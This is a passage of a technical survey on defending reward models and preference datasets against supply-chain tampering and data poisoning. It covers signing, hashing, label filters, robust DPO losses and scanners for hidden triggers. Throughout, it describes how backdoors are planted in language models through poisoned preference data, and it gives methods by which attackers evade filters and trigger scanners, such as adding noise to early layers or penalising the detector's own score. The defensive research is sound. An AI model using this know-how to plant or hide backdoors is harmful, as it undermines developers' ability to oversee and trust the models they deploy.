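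Pinning also helps against a reused account name. The new owner's repository would not contain the old revision, so the download should fail instead of delivering a different model. Pinning would also help against an attacker who changes a file between two requests, as in one of the diffusers flaws, because both requests would refer to the same unchanging revision.

However, pinning a revision ensures only that the files haven't changed. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that copies of the two GGUF models downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that activated it. Someone who pinned that earlier revision would have avoided the activation but kept the malware.

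The team can check whether a file changed between March and December, without relying on the hub, by comparing its cryptographic hashes from the two dates. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing one label in a dataset gives a completely different number. If the hashes match, the file is the same. The chance that a particular altered file has the same hash by accident is about 1 in $2^{256}$, and nobody knows a practical way to construct an altered file that matches.

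The value of this check depends on where the reference hash came from. If the team copies it from the hub's page when it downloads the file, an intruder who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too. A hash that the team recorded itself in March doesn't have this weakness.

Hashes can also differ without tampering. A hash depends on the exact bytes, so saving the same preference pairs in another order or file format changes it. To check one of the reformatted copies of UltraFeedback against the original, a developer would have to convert both to a common format and compare the rows.

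### What a publisher's signature proves

A hash can't show who made a file, so publishers add a digital signature. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification is a common format for this. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the software first hashes every file in the model's repository and lists the results in a manifest. The publisher then signs the manifest. In symbols,

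$$M = \{(p_1, H(f_1)), \ldots, (p_n, H(f_n))\}, \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(M)$$

where $p_i$ is the path of file $f_i$, $H$ is the hash function and $k$ is the publisher's private key. To verify the download, the developer checks $s$ with the matching public key, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. If everything agrees, whoever controlled $k$ signed exactly these files.

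The developer still has to know whose key made the signature. Sigstore, a free signing service, ties each signature to an online identity and uses a short-lived key, so the publisher has no permanent key to protect. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes how a public log then lets others verify the signature. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires users to supply the identity they expect. Without that step, an impostor could sign a fake model under their own name and the signature would be valid.

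A valid signature on a poisoned file proves only who published it. The first release of UltraFeedback contained wrong scores, and it would still have passed verification if OpenBMB had signed it. Hugging Face similarly says that signed changes to a repository guarantee where a file came from, but not that it is safe.

Of the six positions from which someone could tamper, a signature mainly guards against the hub intruder, who can change the files but normally lacks the publisher's key. It also exposes someone who has taken over an old account name. It doesn't help against an annotator, a data vendor, a dataset uploader or a reward model publisher, because they would tamper before the files are signed. With a hosted judge, the developer has no file to verify.

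*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that publishers often sign only the weights or the packaged program and treat templates and configuration files as editable later. The paper's attack used these unsigned files, and it failed when the signature covered the entire release and the defender verified it before use. A reward model's signature should therefore cover the template that prepares the conversation for scoring.

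Many users run quantised models, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. The converted file has a different hash, so the original publisher's signature no longer applies to it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a verifiability gap. A developer who downloads a quantised reward model has to trust whoever converted it, unless they convert the signed original themselves.

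### How widely publishers sign

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the signing standard. Signing can also cover training data, and *Sentry* (2025) treats both datasets and models as files that need authentication.

Fewer people seem to check the signatures, which give no protection unless they are checked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies deliver models to their servers, notes that publishers have begun to sign but that verification at download is still a manual step.

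Nobody appears to have published what share of the reward models or preference datasets on Hugging Face are signed. The hub lets users sign their changes with a personal key, as ordinary software projects do. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.9 billion changes to open-source software and found that 17.59 per cent were signed. Of the signed changes, only 0.02 per cent belonged to the category that includes Sigstore. These figures are a rough guide at best, since people who publish models may have different signing habits.

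### Bills of materials and training records

A developer who knows who published a model may still not know what went into it. An AI bill of materials is a structured list of a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and software. One widely used format, CycloneDX, is now an international standard, ECMA-424. If a dataset turns out to be faulty, a company with good lists can search them for every affected model. For example, when the overlap between the first version of Skywork's data and RewardBench came to light, a company could have used lists that named that version to find the reward models that needed checking.

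By itself, a bill of materials is only the publisher's claim. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that such formats record a model's origins without any cryptographic verification. The publisher's signature on the list would prove only that the publisher made the claim. An honest list can also be incomplete. A list limited to datasets and base models would leave out ArmoRM, whose scores Skywork used to select pairs.

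A signed training record also links a model to the process that produced it. Software developers already use a framework called SLSA to do this for programs. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* explains that SLSA records identify the system that built a program and contain its build instructions, settings and the hashes of the components it used. For a reward model, the equivalent would include the hashes of the preference data, the base model, the training code and the finished weights.

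Sharif proposes a chain of such records from training data to a model's outputs, in which each signed record refers to the one before. A simple version is

$$R_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{k_i}\big(H(\text{inputs}_i),\ \text{settings}_i,\ H(\text{outputs}_i),\ H(R_{i-1})\big)$$

Here $R_1$ might cover the labelling of a dataset, $R_2$ the training of a reward model on it and $R_3$ the training of the policy. Nobody can alter an earlier record without breaking the later ones. With the full chain, an investigator who found a backdoor in a policy could trace it to the exact versions of the data and the reward model. Sharif's proposal is an individual draft, not a standard.

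The chain of signatures proves that each signer vouched for a step, but a dishonest signer can vouch for something false. A publisher could train on poisoned data, then record the hash of a clean dataset. This is harder if an independent service runs the training and writes the record, because the publisher would have to deceive or compromise that service too. It is also hard to check a record by repeating the training, because large runs often give slightly different weights with the same data and settings. The hash of the new weights would therefore usually differ even if the record were true.

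The table compares what would happen in five cases. It assumes that the developer recorded the hash at the first download and requires the original publisher's identity.

| What went wrong | Pinned revision | Recorded hash | Publisher's signature | Signed training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher uploads a worse version later | Keeps the old version | Differs for the new version | Valid | Shows any change in the recorded inputs |
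| An intruder alters the files on the hub | Keeps the old version | Differs | Fails, unless the intruder can also sign as the publisher | Doesn't match the altered weights |
| A stranger takes over the account name | Download fails | Differs | Fails | No valid record from the original publisher |
| The publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned labels | No warning | Matches | Valid | Identifies the dataset but not the poison |
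| The publisher planted a backdoor and lied about the data | No warning | Matches | Valid | Valid if the publisher wrote it; a separate training service could expose the lie |

### Official guidance

Government agencies recommend several of these measures. *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises developers to track where their data comes from, check it with hashes and authenticate revisions with digital signatures. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published the same year by the US standards institute NIST, recommends scanning model files, adopting safer formats such as safetensors, and comparing downloaded training data with hashes from the provider.

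Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against manipulation of their training data and of pre-trained components used in training. A downloaded reward model seems to be such a component, though the article doesn't mention reward models or prescribe a method of protection. The requirement applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring and education. Providers of general-purpose models must separately publish a summary of the content they trained on, but the Act doesn't require them to publish hashes that would let an outsider check which version of a dataset they used.

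## Screening preference data and training that tolerates bad labels

A signed training record can identify the preference dataset used to train a reward model, but it can't show whether somebody falsified the labels. To find that out, the developer has to examine the preference pairs. The developer can also choose a training method that limits the harm from any bad labels the examination misses.

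### Rare strings and repeated phrases

The simplest check is a word count. If an attacker added the same rare string to 212 prompts, that string appears 212 times in the dataset and almost nowhere else, and a short script will list it. A search for near-duplicates also finds reused templates. A language model can refine the search by calculating each prompt's perplexity, which measures how unexpected its words are in context and rises when a word is out of place.

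These checks suit the fixed triggers of the early experiments, but later attackers have designed triggers to evade them. Dutta and colleagues, whose backdoor activates on violent requests written in an angry tone, found that their angry sentences raised perplexity by 2.7 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a rare word. Each sentence appeared only two to four times in the poisoned data. The attack in *AdvBDGen* paraphrases each prompt differently and uses the paraphrase as the trigger, so the poisoned pairs need not share any string.

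Dutta and colleagues tested how much filtering helps. They took data with a poison rate of 10 per cent, filtered it in three ways and trained Llama-3.2-1B on what remained. Two of the filters work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

| Filter | What it removes | Harmful answers with unseen angry triggers | Harmful answers to other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
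| None | Nothing | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| ONION | Prompts with words that raise perplexity | 70.5% | 21.0% |
| Spectral signatures | Samples far out along the main direction in which the embeddings vary | 72.5% | 22.7% |
| Activation clustering | The smaller of two clusters of embeddings | 75.2% | 26.3% |

None of the filters lowered the attack's success rate by more than about five points. Activation clustering had almost no effect on the backdoor and made the model worse on other prompts, probably because it removed unpoisoned safety data.

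### Outlier scores

Duan and colleagues used their attack on image generators to measure how many poisoned pairs such filters catch. The test is hard because the labels are correct and the attacker alters only the pixels of the chosen picture.

Four of their six detectors look for unusual embeddings. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding $g$ lies from the average $\mu$, allowing for how widely the data normally varies in each direction (the covariance $\Sigma$):

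$$D = \sqrt{(g-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (g-\mu)}$$

An isolation forest instead splits the data at random and flags a point if only a few splits separate it from the rest. The last two detectors use a reward model trained on clean data. One flags pairs whose chosen picture scores low, and the other flags pairs whose chosen picture scores only slightly higher than the rejected one, or lower.

AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that the detector flags.

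| Detector | AUROC | Poison caught at 1% false positives | Poison caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, chosen picture | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Distance, difference between the two pictures | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, chosen picture | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Isolation forest, difference | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward for the chosen picture | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
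| Small or negative reward gap | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Flagging 5 per cent of the pairs at random would catch 5 per cent of the poison, and three of the detectors did worse than that. Even the best result may overstate how well the detector finds poison, because the poisoned pictures came from one image generator and the clean ones from 18. The detector may partly have recognised the generator.

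People did no better. In a blind test of 120 of the altered pairs, a majority of the three annotators preferred the attacker's picture in 92 per cent of cases and found something wrong with one pair.

### Most flagged pairs are clean

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pairs are poisoned, and the developer uses the better of the two reward detectors at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It flags 86 poisoned pairs and 4,950 clean ones, so about 1.7 per cent of its flags are correct. Deleting every flagged pair leaves 914 poisoned pairs among 94,964, which lowers the poison rate from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent.

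In general, a filter with detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$ changes the ratio of poisoned to clean pairs by a factor of

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

which is 0.96 here. To bring the poison rate down to 0.1 per cent at the same false positive rate, the filter would have to catch about 91 per cent of the poison.

Sending the flagged pairs to a reviewer avoids discarding clean data, but it helps only if the reviewer can recognise poisoned pairs. A reviewer who can do that has little need for the filter, because 200 pairs picked at random have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned pair, compared with 97 per cent for 200 flagged pairs.

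Flipped labels in text should be easier to detect, because a clean reward model can often tell that the harmful response is marked as chosen. The clean 7B model in Rando and Tramèr's experiments ranked about 73 per cent of pairs correctly. If a developer deleted every pair on which such a model disagreed with the label, as Skywork did with its safety data, the filter would catch about 730 of 1,000 flipped pairs. It would also delete 26,730 honest ones. The poison rate would fall to 0.37 per cent at the cost of more than a quarter of the dataset, including many of the hard cases that a reward model most needs to learn from. (This assumes that the model is as accurate on the attacker's prompts as on others, and that its own training data was clean.)

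### AI auditors

A language model can inexpensively read 100,000 pairs, which would be tedious for people. Dutta and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 450 clean samples from HH-RLHF and 50 poisoned ones, and asked it to label each as clean or poisoned. They repeated the test with three levels of prior knowledge.

- At the first level, the auditor knew only about backdoors in general.
- The second auditor also knew that the attack used emotional triggers, but not how they were worded.
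- The third had a description of the signs to look for, such as an angry sentence with no connection to the request around it.

With each level of extra knowledge, the auditor caught more of the poison and raised fewer false alarms. But a developer facing an unknown attack lacks that knowledge. The best clue also came from the researchers' choice to attach angry sentences to prompts at random. An attacker could remove that clue by writing each sentence to fit its prompt.

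One in ten samples in this test was poisoned, far more than a developer should expect. If an auditor caught 80 per cent of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the clean ones, 64 per cent of its warnings would be correct at that poison rate. If only 0.5 per cent of the samples were poisoned, 7 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

Lai and colleagues got an even lower figure on a different task, using Claude Haiku to search reinforcement learning transcripts for calls to the attacker's outside service. With the best of several prompts, which described unauthorised external requests quite specifically, Haiku raised 22 warnings, of which one was correct, a precision of 4.5 per cent. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 responses, none of which was a call to the service. These results don't carry over directly to preference data. Transcripts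 can contain suspicious actions, but a poisoned pair may contain only a debatable judgment about which of two answers is better.

### Inspecting what the reward model has learned

Another approach is to train a reward model on the suspect data and examine the model's internal activity. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents that activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Individual features often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as hateful content.

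They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs, using the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, and extracted 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how much their activations differed between chosen and rejected responses, had GPT-4o rate the top ones for relevance to safety, and kept 32. They then gave each pair a score, which is high if the chosen response activates the safe features more and the unsafe features less than the rejected response does.

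Pairs at the bottom of this ranking are the most likely to be mislabelled. When Shi and colleagues removed the lowest 4 per cent and retrained, safety accuracy on RewardBench rose from 92.3 to 94.2 per cent for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 per cent for the larger. Removing the same number of pairs at random gave 93.0 and 94.3 per cent. Removing more pairs generally helped less, which they attribute to losing rare but informative pairs.

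The ranking is just as useful to an attacker. Flipping the top 0.5 per cent of pairs lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1 per cent, while flipping random pairs did no harm. Flipping the top 5 per cent lowered it to 71.8 per cent without reducing accuracy on ordinary chat.

*SAFER* does not report how many poisoned pairs the ranking would catch. The formula suggests the ranking would do well against the paper's own attack, since swapping a pair's label reverses the sign of its score and moves it from the top of the list to the bottom. That depends on the features still working properly in a reward model trained on the poisoned pairs. A planted preference for a brand would probably go undetected, because all 32 features concern safety.

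Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, need only the reward model's scores. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. A regression then estimated how much each feature adds to the score:

$$r(t) = \alpha + \sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\, t_\tau + \varepsilon$$

Here $t_\tau$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ accounts for differences between prompts, and $\varepsilon$ is what the features don't explain. Revel and colleagues call $\beta_\tau$ the feature's imprint. They compared two small open reward models trained on the same data, except that one was also trained on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 without HH-RLHF and 2.09 with it, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

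A buyer could use the same regression to look for a planted preference by adding a feature such as "praises company X", but would have to think of the company first. A backdoor is harder to detect because the imprint is an average across the texts. If a trigger reversed the value of harmlessness in 0.5 per cent of them, an imprint of 2.09 would fall only to about 2.07.

Revel and colleagues also found that the model trained on HH-RLHF disagreed with the human label on 26 per cent of the dataset's pairs. GPT-4 Turbo often disagreed with the human label on these pairs too, and many of them were ambiguous. Checking for such disagreement is a reasonable way to choose pairs for a person to reread, but it is much too common in data that nobody has tampered with to indicate an attack.

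Influence estimates trace a bad output back to the training pairs that caused it. The developer compares the gradient of the loss on a training pair with the gradient on a test example, after adjusting for the curvature of the loss. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the pair probably helped to produce the behaviour. Dutta and colleagues used this mathematics to explain why some angry sentences make better triggers than others. A defender needs an example of the bad behaviour to trace, so the method is more useful after an incident than before one.

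### Losses that allow for wrong labels

If screening leaves most of the poison in place, the developer can try to make training less sensitive to it. A standard method for random errors assumes that each label is wrong with a known probability $\epsilon$. Let $\ell$ be the loss on the recorded label and $\ell'$ the loss with the label swapped. The developer trains on

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell - \epsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\epsilon}$$

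which on average equals the loss on the true label. In the margin formula, this replaces $q$, the share of labels that favour response A, with $(q-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$. If every true label favours A and 5 per cent are flipped at random, $q$ is 0.95 and the correction restores it to 1. On prompts with a rare trigger, though, the attacker supplies all the labels and $q$ is 0. The correction turns that into −0.06, so training pushes towards the false preference slightly harder than before.

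In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, proposed a defence against deliberate flips. It builds on their earlier result that flipping a label in a simple form of DPO shifts the gradient by a fixed amount throughout training. The length of that shift for pair $i$ is

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert\Delta\psi_i\rVert$$

where $\Delta\psi_i$ is the difference in features between the two responses. The developer can calculate $s_i$ before training, and it comes out the same whether or not someone has flipped the label.

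The defence, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$, which are the pairs where a false label would do the most damage. It does not try to identify which labels are false. A gentler version keeps all the pairs but gives less weight to those with high $s_i$.

The guarantee assumes that the policy is of the same simple, feature-based type as in their earlier work, that training stays within a limited distance of the reference model, and that the developer knows an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips. Under these conditions, the trained parameters stay within a fixed distance of those that ordinary DPO would have reached on clean labels, whichever labels the attacker flips and however long training lasts.

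That distance depends on how far the defence and the attack together can move the gradient. With $N$ pairs, and $\delta$ as the largest score among those kept, the limit is

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{cost of deleting pairs}} + \underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving flips}}$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest score. Take 100,000 pairs and 1,000 flips, and suppose that the top 1,000 scores average 1.0 and $\delta$ is 0.2. Surviving flips can then move the gradient by at most 0.002, compared with 0.010 in ordinary DPO. But deleting the pairs can move it by up to 0.012, which makes the total higher than with no defence.

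This holds whatever the numbers are. For ordinary DPO the limit is $\sum s_{(j)}/N$, which is already part of the first term, so this formula can never show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Trimming can still help in practice, because the first term is a worst case. If the model would have learned much the same from the deleted pairs as from the rest, deleting them does little harm. In experiments on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Stanford Human Preferences, Yang and colleagues found hard trimming most useful when the attacker had concentrated on high-scoring pairs. They ran only preliminary tests on policies outside the simple class, all of them small, so the guarantee doesn't yet extend to a real language model.

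### Poison that involves no flipped label

A limit on label flips compares the trained model with one trained on the same pairs with honest labels. This covers Rando and Tramèr's attack fairly well, because their triggered prompts are harmless once the labels are corrected, so each poisoned pair counts as one flip.

The comparison fails when the attacker has written the responses. Baumgärtner and colleagues added pairs in which a fluent answer that praised a company beat a worse answer. Many of those labels are defensible, so there may be no error to correct. The attacker can also keep $s_i$ below the cutoff by writing responses whose features differ only slightly, although each such pair then has less effect.

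Duan and colleagues' attack alters pictures but flips no labels, so the guarantee is only that the model will be close to the one that ordinary DPO would produce from the same data, which is the poisoned model. Duan and colleagues expect other forms of robust training to have a similar weakness. Regularisation, which discourages large changes to the model, can shrink the false preference, but the model still learns its direction from the ranking loss, and reinforcement learning then amplifies it.

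### Ensembles and separate suppliers

A developer can instead limit how much of the reward any one supplier controls, which doesn't require counting or even recognising false labels. One way is to train several reward models, each on a different supplier's data, and combine their scores. A single dishonest supplier then corrupts only one of the models. Splitting the pooled data at random doesn't isolate the poison, because if 1 per cent of the pairs are poisoned and the developer splits them into five sets, each model still trains on about 1 per cent poison.

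How the scores are combined also matters. For example, on a triggered prompt, four uncorrupted models might score a refusal at 2 and a harmful answer at −2, while the corrupted one scores them at −4 and 3.

| Rule | Refusal | Harmful answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −4 | −2 | Harmful answer |
| Average | 0.8 | −1 | Refusal |
| Median | 2 | −2 | Refusal |

If a developer trains a separate reward model on each of five suppliers' data, using the lowest of the five scores lets one corrupted model give every refusal a low score. An average can also fail if the corrupted model uses a much wider range of scores, so the developer should put the models on a common scale first. An attacker would have to corrupt three of the five suppliers to control the median. The drawbacks are that the developer has to train five models, each on a fifth of the data, and that the models may still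 share biases if they have the same base model.

A developer using DPO has no reward models to combine, but can average the weights of several policies. Dutta and colleagues merged their poisoned Llama-3.2-1B with a copy trained on clean data. Averaging the two equally cut the attack's success on unseen triggers from 75.8 to 53.2 per cent, the largest drop among the six defences they tried. When the poisoned model made up 80 per cent of the average, success was still 71.8 per cent. The test also assumed that the developer already had a clean model, which the developer could use instead of the poisoned one.

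Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest getting SFT data and reward model data from separate suppliers, which costs less. Their test with a clean reward model and Sanderson and colleagues' PPO results both support this, but separation doesn't help against DPO attacks that need only poisoned preference data. It also fails if both suppliers copied from the same public dataset, so the developer has to ask where each got its data.

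## Scanning models for hidden triggers

Data filters and separate suppliers don't help a developer who downloads a finished reward model or policy and never sees the data behind it. That developer can only examine the model itself. Several research groups have built scanners for this situation, nearly all of them for models that generate text. (These are separate from the malware scanners that hubs run.)

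### Why random testing fails

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 of them. If the trigger is a sequence of two tokens, the number of possible triggers is

$$128{,}000^2 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{10}$$

so a random pair has about one chance in 16 billion of matching it. A tester who tried 1,000 pairs a second would need about 190 days to get through them all. For three tokens the figure is 66,000 years, and that assumes one test prompt per candidate.

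The real odds are somewhat better, because backdoors often respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In a small Gemma model, one token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words can also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. But a random string is still very unlikely to resemble the trigger, so a scanner needs a way to narrow the search.

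### The trojan-finding competition

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five copies of LLaMA-2 7B. The organisers had poisoned each copy with a different trigger through RLHF on the harmless half of HH-RLHF. For each model, participants had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question.

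They also received a clean reward model, trained on the same data without the poison. The task was to find the string $t$ that minimises

$$\sum_{q} r\big(q,\ \text{LLM}(q+t)\big)$$

where $q$ runs over the questions and $r$ is the clean reward model's score. The reward model saved participants from reading thousands of answers, and its scores also told them when a string was partly right. The winning team started from random tokens, replaced one at a time and kept every change that lowered the score.

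That search is infeasible with all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so the two best teams first compared the models' embeddings for each token. All five models had the same base, and the tokens in a model's trigger had appeared unusually often in its training, so their embeddings should have changed more than those of other tokens. For four of the models, this comparison cut the winning team's list to between 33 and 62 tokens. A list of 62 tokens gives about 900 million strings of length five, compared with $3\times10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary.

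The final score was the sum of the average rewards from the five models, and participants aimed for the lowest total. The total was 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the true triggers. The top three of 12 submissions scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4. The runner-up found one trigger exactly and another except for its last punctuation mark.

The contest was easier than a real audit. The organisers poisoned 25 per cent of the data, five times what Rando and Tramèr needed, and gave hints about the triggers. A developer who suspects a downloaded reward model is also unlikely to have four sibling models with different triggers, and may not have a clean model to check it against.

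### Strings that work but are not the trigger

For one model, the winning team found a string that made the answers more harmful than the real trigger did, even though the two shared no tokens. Many strings that nobody planted can break a model's safety training, so it is hard to tell whether a string found by a search is a planted trigger.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) studied this problem on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Searches that used gradients to choose tokens never recovered the planted trigger and kept finding general-purpose jailbreak strings instead.

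A much cruder method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and tried every entry on about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 cases and was among the top three in 17. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger and would have to try the whole vocabulary, which would still cover only triggers one token long.

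Some of those first-place rankings also mean little. In one Qwen3-4B model, trained to call harmful prompts safe when the trigger was present, 97 per cent of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to break is itself suspicious. They could also remove most of the false candidates by measuring how strongly each string suppressed the model's internal response to harmful requests, since planted triggers usually suppressed it more than jailbreak strings did.

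Triggers defined by meaning are harder to identify precisely. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond to various ways of naming one US politician, the names of two others also set off the backdoor, up to 97 per cent of the time. A scanner could detect such a backdoor without identifying which trigger the attacker had chosen. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind from a model's internal activity when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

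### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that doesn't require the defender to know the trigger or the bad behaviour. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text and works in four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then invents a message and often an answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more often and more accurately than their clean ones.
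2. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs together and looks for short runs of characters that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, described below. The ten candidates with the lowest loss go on to the last step.
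4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers substantially.

The loss for a candidate $x$, averaged over the prompts, is

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate's tokens through attention, the mechanism that lets a model use one part of a text when it processes another. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the output becomes unusually predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model becomes unlikely to give its normal answer.

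The scanner identified 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat one fixed sentence. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, it found a working trigger in five of six models, though one of those triggers looked nothing like the original. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. On the same models, the scanner also outperformed two earlier scanners, one of which had to be given the bad behaviour in advance.

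None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. When the scan missed a backdoor, it usually did so at the second or third step, because the trigger did not make the list of recurring strings or the top ten.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that its scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The paper adds that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it exactly.

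Poisoned preference data poses a further problem. Microsoft planted all its backdoors through SFT. The losses in PPO and DPO cover only the responses, so the policy is under less pressure to memorise a trigger that appears only in prompts. Nobody seems to have measured how much this weakens the scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) ran the scanner on its own backdoor and found that memorisation can be weak even after SFT.

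### Methods that compare the suspect with a clean model

A defender with a trusted model from the same family can look for differences and doesn't have to rely on memorised text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned suspect and break the difference down into directions:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

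Fine-tuning changed a layer's output most along the directions $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$. The method keeps the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer. It then runs the model on ordinary conversations, records how closely the model's activity lines up with each direction, and flags any later prompt whose alignment falls outside the recorded range.

In nine set-ups, including models from the trojan competition, the method in *Watch the Weights* flagged between 93 and 100 per cent of prompts with the trigger and less than 1 per cent of ordinary ones. It needs no triggered prompts to learn from. A standard statistical method could separate the triggered prompts in one competition model when it had 313 of them to learn from, but not when it had 10. But the *Watch the Weights* method detects a trigger only when somebody uses it, so a buyer can't just run the method once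 before accepting a model.

Haselhorst and colleagues train a public model, which they assume to be clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but is never trained on the trigger. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models disagree. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to rank high, which gives the defender clues about the trigger.

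They tested the method on 518 groups of prompts that a language model had written without being told of any backdoor. On a ranking scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 and 0.91 for two of the competition's RLHF-poisoned models, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For a model with a fixed trigger like the one in Microsoft's first test, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. A prompt could count as relevant because of either the trigger or the bad behaviour, so a high score doesn't mean that a reader could work out the trigger from the top of the list. An attacker who trained the suspect model to resemble the clean one couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

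Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that never runs the suspect at all. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. Let $x_k$ be the base model's internal representation of token $k$ when it enters a layer. The method calculates

$$z_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x_k\rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

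where $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean reference. The average $\mu_k$ and spread $s_k$ come from comparing clean fine-tuned models with one another. This correction is essential, because even two unrelated clean models largely agree on which tokens have the biggest raw values. In one test the method found the trigger in three of three designs with the correction and in none without it.

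On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the scan's top candidate was one of the trigger's own tokens in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The scan still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the first six layers untouched. But it failed in all 16 cases when the attacker left the first 13 layers out of the backdoor training and then altered them in other ways. Adding random noise to those layers was enough to defeat the scan and did not weaken the backdoor.

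A second successful attack added the defender's formula to the training loss as a penalty. The method then failed on both designs at every penalty strength, while the backdoor worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place the method examines, so a longer list of candidates would have found it, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms such a list would cause. The models were small, the task was artificial, and an eighth of the training examples contained the trigger.

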